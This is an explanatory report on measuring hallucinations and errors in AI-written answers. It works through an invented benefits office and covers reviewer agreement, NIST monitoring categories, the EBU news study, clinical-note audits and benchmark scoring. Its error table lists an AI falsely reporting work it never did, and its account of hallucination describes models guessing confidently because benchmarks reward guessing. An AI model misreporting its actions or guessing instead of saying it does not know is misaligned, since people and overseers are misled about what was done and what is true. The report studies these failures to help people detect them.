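# Monitoring the quality of generative AI output: measuring errors, human review and the limits of assurance

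## What it means to control the quality of AI output

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Offices that use it for writing usually rely on a large language model, a program that has been fitted to an enormous body of text and writes one small piece at a time. Some of what it writes is wrong. Quality control means finding out how often that happens, noticing when the rate changes, and keeping people able to stop or correct the output. Factories and software teams have done similar work for decades, but a language model makes it harder because the same request can produce different answers and a wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one.

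In a hypothetical benefits office, with invented figures, an AI assistant drafts 20,000 answers a week to claimants' questions from a policy handbook, and 4% of the drafts are wrong. A second language model, known as an LLM judge, grades every draft. It flags 80% of the wrong answers (its catch rate) and 5% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). Flagged answers wait for a human reviewer, and the rest go out at once. In an average week, 800 drafts are wrong. The judge flags 640 of them, along with 960 correct ones. The remaining 160 wrong answers reach claimants without human review. This example assumes the 4% error rate, but a real office would see only the 1,600 flags and would have to work out how many were correct and how many wrong answers the judge had missed.

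### How a language model produces text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a huge collection of documents. Post-training then adjusts them so that the model follows instructions and produces fewer falsehoods. No step in this procedure looks up a fact. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, describes the model as predicting plausible continuations. The benefits assistant first runs a search that finds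 handbook passages and places them in the request. This makes correct continuations much more probable, but the model still generates the answer token by token.

Picking a token normally involves chance, so two runs of the same request can diverge at any word. Operators can remove the chance by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Commercial services still do not give identical answers at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding and to the way servers group requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: add 0.1 to 10²⁰, then subtract 10²⁰, and the computer returns 0, but do the subtraction first and it returns 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch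 affects the order in which the chip adds its numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same account, and both groups describe software that removes the effect, so the variation is avoidable. However, an office that buys access to a model over the internet rarely gets to choose whether the service uses such software. It has to assume that one correct answer in a test does not guarantee the next, and that an investigator who resends a claimant's question may not see the answer the claimant saw.

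Fluency misleads because a model can write a faultless sentence containing a detail for which it has no basis. Models learn patterns well, and grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but a date of birth follows no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm could learn to label them with the animal's birthday. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). One answered with a statistical term, another with an investment fund and the third with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

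### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this behaviour. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The argument has two parts, one about training and one about grading.

The first half compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense the harder task, since a program that writes only valid statements must implicitly have sorted them from the invalid ones. To make this exact, the authors divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of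 possible errors. The authors prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining pushes towards zero. If both are negligible and the model misjudges 20% of the test items, at least 40% of what it writes will be wrong.

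Models do badly when there is no pattern to learn, as with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a rule of thumb that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every statement in the training text is true. A finished product can still avoid such errors. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise prints "I don't know" never hallucinates, and post-training could in principle move a language model towards declining to answer instead of guessing.

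According to the second half of the argument, post-training has not done so because developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, and most of these reward guessing over abstaining. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at someone's birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave a little.

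OpenAI illustrates the effect on rankings with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made nearly three times as many errors. However, the models differ in more than their readiness to guess.

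In 2026, Kalai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing a simple safeguard on four models that were then recent. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers, inferred from the published scores, fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would accept slightly fewer right answers for so many fewer wrong ones, but measured by accuracy alone, the safeguard made GPT-5 worse. The other three models showed the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring to penalize wrong answers.

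The first half of the argument deserves more confidence than the second because it is a theorem that anyone can check, whoever employs its authors. Vempala described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the later experiment tests the incentive on one set of questions. The experiment shows which way accuracy scoring pushes developers, but how much this contributes to any given model's error rate remains unmeasured. The birthday result also concerns facts that a model must recall from training, whereas the benefits assistant is given the relevant handbook passages, so the theorem does not provide an error rate for the office. The argument about grading applies more directly, and the office should expect the assistant to answer confidently even when the handbook does not cover a claimant's case.

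### Naming the errors

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) define it as false information that a language model outputs. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* also includes logically inconsistent text. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviews 21 sources but does not pool their numbers, partly because the sources define the term differently.

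For an office that works from documents, a serviceable definition of hallucination is output that states something false or unsupported as if it were established. Suppose the handbook gives claimants 30 days to appeal and the assistant writes, without qualification, that they have 60. (This example and the next few are as invented as the office.)

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if the documents that the system received support it. An answer can be one without the other. If the handbook still prints last year's savings limit and the assistant copies it, the answer is faithful but false. If the assistant correctly adds that the office closes on Monday for a public holiday, which the handbook doesn't mention, the answer is true but unfaithful. Under the definition above, this second answer counts as a hallucination even though it is true, because a reviewer who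 has only the handbook cannot tell it from an invention. Researchers make a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which Kalai and colleagues describe as contradicting the training data or external reality.

An omission is necessary information that is missing from the output. For example, an answer may correctly explain how to claim a heating grant but leave out that applications close on Friday. This can do as much damage as giving a false date, and checking whether each sentence is true will not reveal it.

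To count these errors, someone has to decide the right verdict on each answer. A reference label is the verdict that the office treats as correct, usually one that experts reach under a written rule. For example, two benefits officers read the heating-grant answer, apply a rule that answers must include deadlines, and mark it "wrong: omission". Engineers often call such labels "ground truth", but the term overstates their certainty, because two other officers might have judged the answer differently.

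### The control loop

With those terms the office can set up a loop. It starts by recording every output, along with the claimant's question, the handbook passages that the search step found and the model version. The office needs this record to investigate an output later, because a second run may produce a different answer.

The judge then scores every draft. This costs little, but the judge flags some correct answers and passes some wrong ones, so people also have to read a sample that includes answers the judge passed. In the invented office, 18,400 answers a week go out without a flag, and about one in 115 is wrong. A reviewer who reads only flagged drafts will never see those errors.

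The office estimates its error rate from the scores and the sample together. It can't use the raw count of flags, because the judge flags 8% of drafts when 4% are wrong. The office compares the estimate with a limit set in advance and alerts a named person if the estimate crosses it. That person acts, perhaps by holding all answers on one topic for review, restoring an earlier version of the model or writing to claimants who received bad advice. A repair changes the system, so earlier estimates no longer describe what claimants receive, and the office returns to recording and scoring.

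### Testing, monitoring, oversight and assurance

Four activities draw on this loop, and people often use their names interchangeably. In testing before release, the developer or the office can still choose the questions, and nobody depends on the answers. The benefits office might put 500 past questions to the assistant and have officers mark the results. Monitoring, as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it, is any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation. The paper argues that monitoring has to complement testing because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. For example, claimants will ask about a benefit that began last week, which no set of past questions covers.

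Human oversight means that people can see what the system is doing and can stop or correct it. Measuring errors is not enough, because an office could know its exact error rate and still have nobody with the authority to switch the assistant off. Human review is not enough either if the reviewer approves every flagged draft without reading it.

Assurance is justified confidence, open to outside scrutiny, that a system will stay within stated limits. If the office tells an ombudsman that fewer than one in 50 of the answers it sends are wrong, assurance requires a method and records that the ombudsman can examine. The boundary between assurance and monitoring is unsettled in practice. In workshops for the study by Rao and colleagues, participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and one asked how anyone can trust organisations to monitor their own compliance.

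### NIST's six categories of monitoring

That study is report AI 800-4, published in March 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with help from three language models. It held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI consortium. The literature review meanwhile grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and revised the categories based on their comments.

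The method is suited to identifying what practitioners worry about, but it cannot show which kinds of monitoring work. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The attendance is also uncertain, because the report gives a total of over 250 but its figures for the three events (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Rao and colleagues present the gaps they collected, above all the lack of agreed methods, as their main contribution. Their categories are still the most convenient common vocabulary available.

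| Category | What it measures | In the invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The share of answers that are wrong, week by week |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and the quality of outputs | Whether claimants can follow the answers |
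| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Messages written to trick the assistant |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether stored questions meet privacy rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Whether people stop claiming money they are due |

Output quality falls under both functionality and human factors. The definition of human factors explicitly mentions high-quality outputs, but the problems most relevant to an error rate, such as missing reference labels and drift (a change over time in the inputs, the system or its error rate), appear under functionality. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. An office that assigns them to separate teams should expect trouble with problems that fall under more than one category. For example, a failure in the handbook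 search is an operational fault that gives claimants a wrong answer.

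## Deciding what counts as an error

The benefits office can count wrong answers consistently only if its officers apply the same written rule. The rule has to be precise enough that two officers who read an answer separately usually agree on whether it is wrong.

### Writing the rule

Asking reviewers whether an answer is accurate leaves too much to their judgment. A list of error types works better if each type comes with a test they can carry out. The list below, which uses invented examples, would suit the office.

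| Type | The reviewer's test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing the assistant received supports the statement | A "winter travel grant" that does not exist |
| Contradiction of the source | A passage the assistant received gives a different answer | 60 days to appeal, where the handbook gives 30 |
| Omission | The answer lacks a point on the office's list of required points for that topic | A heating-grant answer with no closing date |
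| Outdated fact | The statement was once true but was false on the day of the answer | Last year's savings limit |
| Wrong citation | The cited passage does not exist or does not support the statement | A correct rule with the wrong paragraph number |
| False report of work done | The system's log contains no such action | "I have sent your form to the appeals team", when it sent nothing |

The tests need different evidence. A reviewer can find a contradiction by checking the handbook, but needs the system's log to find a false report of work done. Outdated facts are awkward because they can match an out-of-date source, like the old savings limit in the handbook. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives a real example in its guide for developers and newsrooms, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Microsoft's Copilot stated that NATO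 had 30 members and correctly cited a 2023 news story, but NATO had 32 members by the time of the answer.

The toolkit lists 38 kinds of failure in seven groups, and they overlap. In May 2025 ChatGPT told Finland's public broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although the page it cited showed that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The answer was out of date and contradicted its source. Reviewers should be free to give such an answer both labels, but the office should count it as one wrong answer. One advantage of a shorter list is that two reviewers who agree that an answer is wrong are less likely to choose different labels for it.

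Reviewers also have to grade severity, and two studies show ways to do it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls an error in AI-written notes of medical consultations "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the EBU and the BBC, journalists graded chatbots' answers to questions about the news and called an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. The medical rule is easier to apply consistently because it ties the grade to a decision that someone will make. The benefits office could copy it by calling an error serious if a claimant who relied on the answer could lose money or miss a deadline.

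Even a carefully worded rule will leave borderline cases. ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience" where its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster's evaluator thought the difference very relevant, but another reader might have accepted the paraphrase. The EBU gave its journalists worked examples showing how to tell minor issues from significant ones for every question on the form. An office can collect its own examples by adding each difficult case to the rule, with the verdict and the reason.

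Severity also depends on how many people an error reaches. Asgari and colleagues graded major errors a second time on a scale borrowed from medical-device safety. The scale combines the likelihood of harm with its consequences, and ranks a severe injury to several patients above the same injury to one. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related engineering method, which lists the ways a product can fail and ranks them by risk. At the benefits office, a single outdated page in the handbook could put the same wrong savings limit into hundreds of answers.

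Finally, the rule has to cover answers that a reviewer cannot decide. Reviewers who are forced to give a verdict will guess, so the form needs a "cannot tell" option. The EBU's journalists had one, and they chose it for 41 of 2,709 answers (1.5%) when judging factual accuracy and for 123 (4.5%) when judging whether an answer separated opinion from fact. Even a few undecided answers matter when the error rate is also small. If officers find 40 wrong answers and 15 undecided ones in a sample of 1,000, the error rate lies between 4% and 5.5%, and the office should publish both figures until a named officer has settled the 15. That officer should judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, as the EBU's journalists did, so that an answer that was right at the time is not counted as wrong because the rules later changed.

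### Choosing the unit

Suppose officers check 100 answers, each containing 10 claims, meaning separately checkable statements. They find 20 false claims, spread over eight answers, and three of those answers are seriously wrong. The office could truthfully report an error rate of 2% (20 of 1,000 claims), 8% (8 of 100 answers with any false claim) or 3% (3 of 100 answers with serious errors).

The claim rate helps engineers compare two versions of the assistant because it uses all the detail in each answer, but it is a poor guide to harm. If the assistant added 10 true claims to every answer, the rate would halve to 1% while the same eight claimants still received wrong information. The 8% figure describes what claimants receive, although it gives a wrong telephone number the same weight as a wrong appeal deadline. The 3% figure comes closest to measuring harm, but it rests on only three cases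 and on the reviewers' sense of severity, so it will vary more from one sample to the next.

Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how the errors cluster. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being false, a 10-claim answer would have a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of having no errors, so roughly 18 answers in 100 would contain a false claim. The officers found eight because false claims came in groups, as they would if the search step supplied the wrong handbook page and the assistant based a whole answer on it.

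A count of claims cannot capture omissions, because a missing statement is not among the 1,000 that the officers checked. The office can instead measure missing points as a share of the points its list requires, or count the answers that lack something necessary.

Even when the unit is a whole answer, the error rate depends on which answers are included in the total. In the EBU's results, 128 answers had a significant problem with a direct quotation. That is 4.7% of all 2,709 answers, but 12% of the 1,053 that contained a quotation. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a quotation. The benefits office's 4% is a share of all drafts, and a draft counts as wrong if it contains an error of any type or grade.

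### Measuring agreement between reviewers

To find out whether the rule works, two officers mark the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers with these results:

| | Second officer: wrong | Second officer: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer: wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First officer: right | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two officers agree on 960 of the 1,000 answers, or 96%. The figure is high mostly because errors are rare. Two officers who each picked 40 answers at random and marked them wrong would be expected to agree on about 92.3% of answers. The probability that both would mark a given answer wrong is 0.04 × 0.04, and the probability that both would mark it right is 0.96 × 0.96, which add up to 92.3%.

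Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most by which it could exceed it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is so low because the officers agreed on only 20 of the 60 answers that at least one of them marked wrong.

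Both officers would report an error rate of 4%, so comparing their totals would not show that they disagree about which answers are wrong. The office's overall rate would depend on how it combined their verdicts. It would be 2% if the office counted only the answers that both officers marked wrong, and 6% if it counted every answer that at least one of them marked wrong.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common errors are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of wrong answers and wrongly mark 1% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa is about 0.80 if half the answers are wrong and about 0.70 if 4% are, although their skill is the same. An office that tests its officers on a batch with an unusually high share of known errors will therefore get a misleadingly high kappa. No single pass mark suits every task, and the office should publish the four counts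 in the table beside the kappa.

It should also calculate kappa separately for each type of error, since an overall value can hide poor agreement on one type. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and an LLM judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kim also warns that high agreement does not prove that two judges are measuring the same thing. Two officers who both overlook omissions, for example, will agree closely.

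The office can use the 40 disputed answers to find out what to repair. In some, one officer will have missed an error and will say so on a second look. If this happens often, the officers probably need more time per answer. Other disputes will come from a gap in the rule, such as whether a deadline counts as a required point when the claimant did not ask about dates. The office should then amend the rule and mark the affected answers again. A third officer decides any disputes that remain. The office should keep the original verdicts, because agreement after discussion is a poor measure of how clear the rule was. The third officer also needs to read some answers that both colleagues passed, or errors that both missed will never be found.

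### Why published error rates cannot be compared

The two studies quoted above produced headline rates of 1.47% and 45%. These figures do not show that AI-written clinical notes are 30 times as reliable as chatbots' answers about the news.

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments on notes that GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, and most experiments changed the instructions or steps for producing the notes. For each of the 450 notes, two doctors marked every sentence that the transcript did not support as a hallucination, and every clinically relevant transcript sentence missing from the note as an omission. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%)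 were omissions, 286 of them major.

The researchers conclude that a hallucination is more likely to cause harm than an omission, since 44% of hallucinations were major compared with 17% of omissions. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so an office that tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad designs. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it. That design produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and the researchers rejected it. The two best designs had far fewer major errors. One produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced one major hallucination and 10 major omissions.

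Asgari and colleagues call these results better than human performance, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Those figures include minor errors. With minor omissions included, the second of the two designs left out 84 things in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is much closer to the human figure of four. The researchers also had clinicians write notes and marked them under the same rule. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product the experiments were meant to improve, and the company's senior clinicians made the final judgements. An independent group should repeat the work before anyone relies on the comparison with humans.

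In the news study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded the answers without being told which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least one issue of any severity in 81%. Sourcing was the most common source of significant issues (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

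| | Clinical notes | News answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A sentence | A whole answer |
| What the headline rate includes | Hallucinations of any severity | Significant issues of any type, including missing sources and context |
| What reviewers compared the output with | The transcript | The facts on that day, the cited sources and the journalist's view of adequate context |
| Who decided | Two doctors, then a senior clinician | A journalist's grade, which project teams then checked |
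| Headline rate | 1.47% | 45% |

Including omissions, the 450 clinical notes contained 370 major errors. The share of notes with a major error would be 82% if each error fell in a different note, and far lower if the errors clustered. The published totals are not enough to determine which happened. Even an exact share would not be comparable with the EBU's 45%, because clinical notes do not cite web pages and so cannot contain the sourcing errors that dominate the news results.

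Those sourcing errors affect the ranking of the assistants. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, the next worst. Most of these issues involved sourcing, where an answer with no direct sources counted as a significant issue. On factual accuracy, Gemini had the fewest significant failures of the four, at 14% of answers, while ChatGPT had the most, at 20%. A newsroom that needs links it can check would therefore rank the assistants differently from a reader who wants only the facts.

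The checking procedures differ too. The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant issue that the journalists had reported, but the EBU describes no such review of the answers the journalists had passed. This process is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. Neither Asgari and colleagues, in their main text, nor the EBU, in its account of its methods, reports kappa or any other measure of agreement between reviewers, so readers cannot tell how much either error rate depends on who the reviewers were.

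Medical research has the same problem. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. This wide range probably reflects differences in how the studies counted hallucinations as well as differences between the systems.

Error rates can be compared over time when the method stays fixed. The BBC had run a similar study a few months before the EBU's international one, and the EBU compared the two rounds using only the BBC's answers and only the questions that both rounds had measured in similar ways. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Comparing the first round's 51% with the international figure of 45% would have mixed changes in the assistants with differences in countries, languages and reviewers.

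No second international round seems to have followed. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's report on a July 2026 EBU event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cited the October 2025 figures. The nearest thing to a successor is a Polish replication by the readership research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that 46% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity had at least one significant error.

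This figure is close to the EBU's 45%, but the company put only 60 queries to each assistant, and the result varied from 33% on material from national newspapers to 67% on material from luxury women's magazines. A different mix of topics would have given a different total. The benefits office's error rate will likewise rise when claimants' questions shift from easy topics to hard ones.

### When there is no agreed answer

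Some questions have no reference answer. The handbook might leave hardship payments to an officer's discretion, so two experienced officers might decide the same case differently. A third officer could break the tie, but the resulting label would make the answer look more certain than any of them believes it to be.

Often a reviewer can still find something definite to check. When Czech Radio asked Perplexity about surrogacy, the assistant presented it as banned, but Czech law does not regulate it. Similarly, an answer that promises a claimant a discretionary payment is wrong, whatever the officer later decides.

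Reviewers can also grade how an answer handles a dispute without settling the dispute themselves. One of the EBU's questions was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The journalists could judge whether an answer attributed opinions to the people who held them and gave enough context. They found significant issues other than sourcing in 40% of answers to this question, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. For hardship payments, officers could check that the answer says the payment is discretionary, lists the handbook's factors and tells the claimant how to apply.

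If experts still disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, the office should record how they split and report those answers separately. Suppose experts disagree about 30 of 1,000 sampled answers, and 40 of the other 970 are wrong. The office would report an error rate of 4.1% among the answers experts agreed on, and add that they disagreed about 3% of the sample. When officers keep disagreeing about the same question, the person responsible for the policy should decide it and amend the handbook, since claimants who ask a human officer are presumably getting inconsistent answers too.

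## Testing for errors before release

Once the benefits office has a rule for marking answers, it can test the assistant before any claimant depends on it. It can start with published benchmarks, which take little effort to use because others have already run them. Hallucination benchmarks are of three kinds: short factual questions, answers that must be based on a supplied text, and long answers that a grader splits into separate claims. None of them uses the office's handbook, so the office also needs its own test.

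### Short questions without documents

The simplest tests check whether a model can state a single fact without looking it up. SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 such questions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each was meant to have a single answer that is supported by evidence and should not change over time. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. Grading is quick because the answers are short, but OpenAI's paper leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones.

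Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes Google's replacement, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. In the research group Epoch AI's own tests on this set, the best score so far is 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, scored 74% in those tests.

These scores depend heavily on how the tester words the request. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that Epoch used to give each model only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction that calls the exercise a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average before the change, and declined under 1% after it. The change suits a test of how many facts a model has learned, but it makes the 94% a poor guide to how often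 the same model would be wrong if it were free to decline.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then marks each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100.

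When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the new version, with 54.

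### Answers tied to a supplied text

The benefits assistant works from handbook passages, so tests of faithfulness are more relevant to it than tests of recall. In Google's FACTS Grounding, each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) explains that several judge models grade each response in two phases. They first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the request, then count the rest as accurate only if the document fully supports them. Without the first check, a model could score well by just copying a sentence from the document.

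*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% on this test, plus or minus 2.1 points. The best 2026 score comes from a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which listed GPT-5.2 in first place on 25 March with 76.17%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2. A response can also fail the test by not doing what the user asked, so the other 24% is not a hallucination rate.

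Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection software, runs a leaderboard that compares how often language models hallucinate when summarizing text. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, with instructions to use only the information in each article. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

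Vectara leaves refusals out of this rate. A model could therefore rank higher by declining to summarise the hardest articles, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate and limits its list of the top 25 to models that answered at least 95% of the time. When Vectara launched the current set of articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. An office that chose a model on capability alone might therefore get less faithful summaries. However, the ranking depends on one company's detector, so any mistakes the detector makes affect the published rates. The rates also don't count omissions.

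### Long answers split into claims

A long answer can be right in most places and wrong in a few. To measure this, FActScore (2023) breaks a generated biography into single claims, called atomic facts. In the benefits office, "You have 30 days to appeal and must use the blue form" would become two claims. *IUQ* (2026) describes one way to check them. The software fetches the relevant Wikipedia article, picks out the passages most similar to each claim, and asks GPT-4o whether the claim is correct. The score is the share of claims that pass.

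FActScore's method of extracting claims works only for biographies, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Later methods cover more subjects. LongFact supplies 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and the program SAFE checks the answers by searching the web for every claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) summarizes SAFE and several of its successors. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so it would skip a line such as "We hope this helps". It also takes neighbouring sentences into account, which matters when a claim begins with "it" or "they". VeriFact adds missing context to a claim before checking it. FaStFact saves money by searching only when an initial check leaves doubt, and it reads longer extracts because short search snippets often lack the evidence.

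All of these programs can split a sentence badly, miss the relevant evidence or misjudge it. Their scores also depend on choices that a reader may not notice. *IUQ* used only 50 of LongFact's prompts, chosen because each had its own Wikipedia entry, and checked the claims against Wikipedia instead of the web. Its results are therefore not comparable with results from running all 2,280 prompts through SAFE, even if both are reported as LongFact results. Scores also vary widely with the prompts and model. OpenAI's published hallucination rates for seven of its models, tested without web browsing on two sets of LongFact prompts and on FActScore, ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%.

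*HalluHard* (February 2026) is a harder test, with 950 multi-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and coding. A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails the check. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of the time, hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so these figures are dated, but they still show that many errors remain when a model has access to sources.

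### How scoring changes the ranking

Suppose two systems take the same 100-question test. System A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 35.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% (30 of 30) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
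| Google's score for SimpleQA Verified | 70% | 73% |
| One point per right answer, one off per wrong answer | 40 | 55 |
| One point per right answer, three off per wrong answer | −20 | 45 |

A is more accurate, but B does better on every other measure. Google's score combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the system got right. It uses the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. B answered 60 of its 65 attempted questions correctly (92%), which puts it slightly ahead of A on Google's score. Epoch reports plain accuracy for the same benchmark because it is easier to interpret, so Google and Epoch could rank A and B in opposite orders.

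The third row is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. It measures how often a system gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. A user who wants to know how often answers are wrong needs the second row. A system that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a system with a low rate can get many questions wrong. Jackson and colleagues class Claude 4.5 Haiku as relatively reliable because its hallucination rate was only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly and got about 22% of all questions wrong. On the original version of the test, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can achieve that by declining almost every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few.

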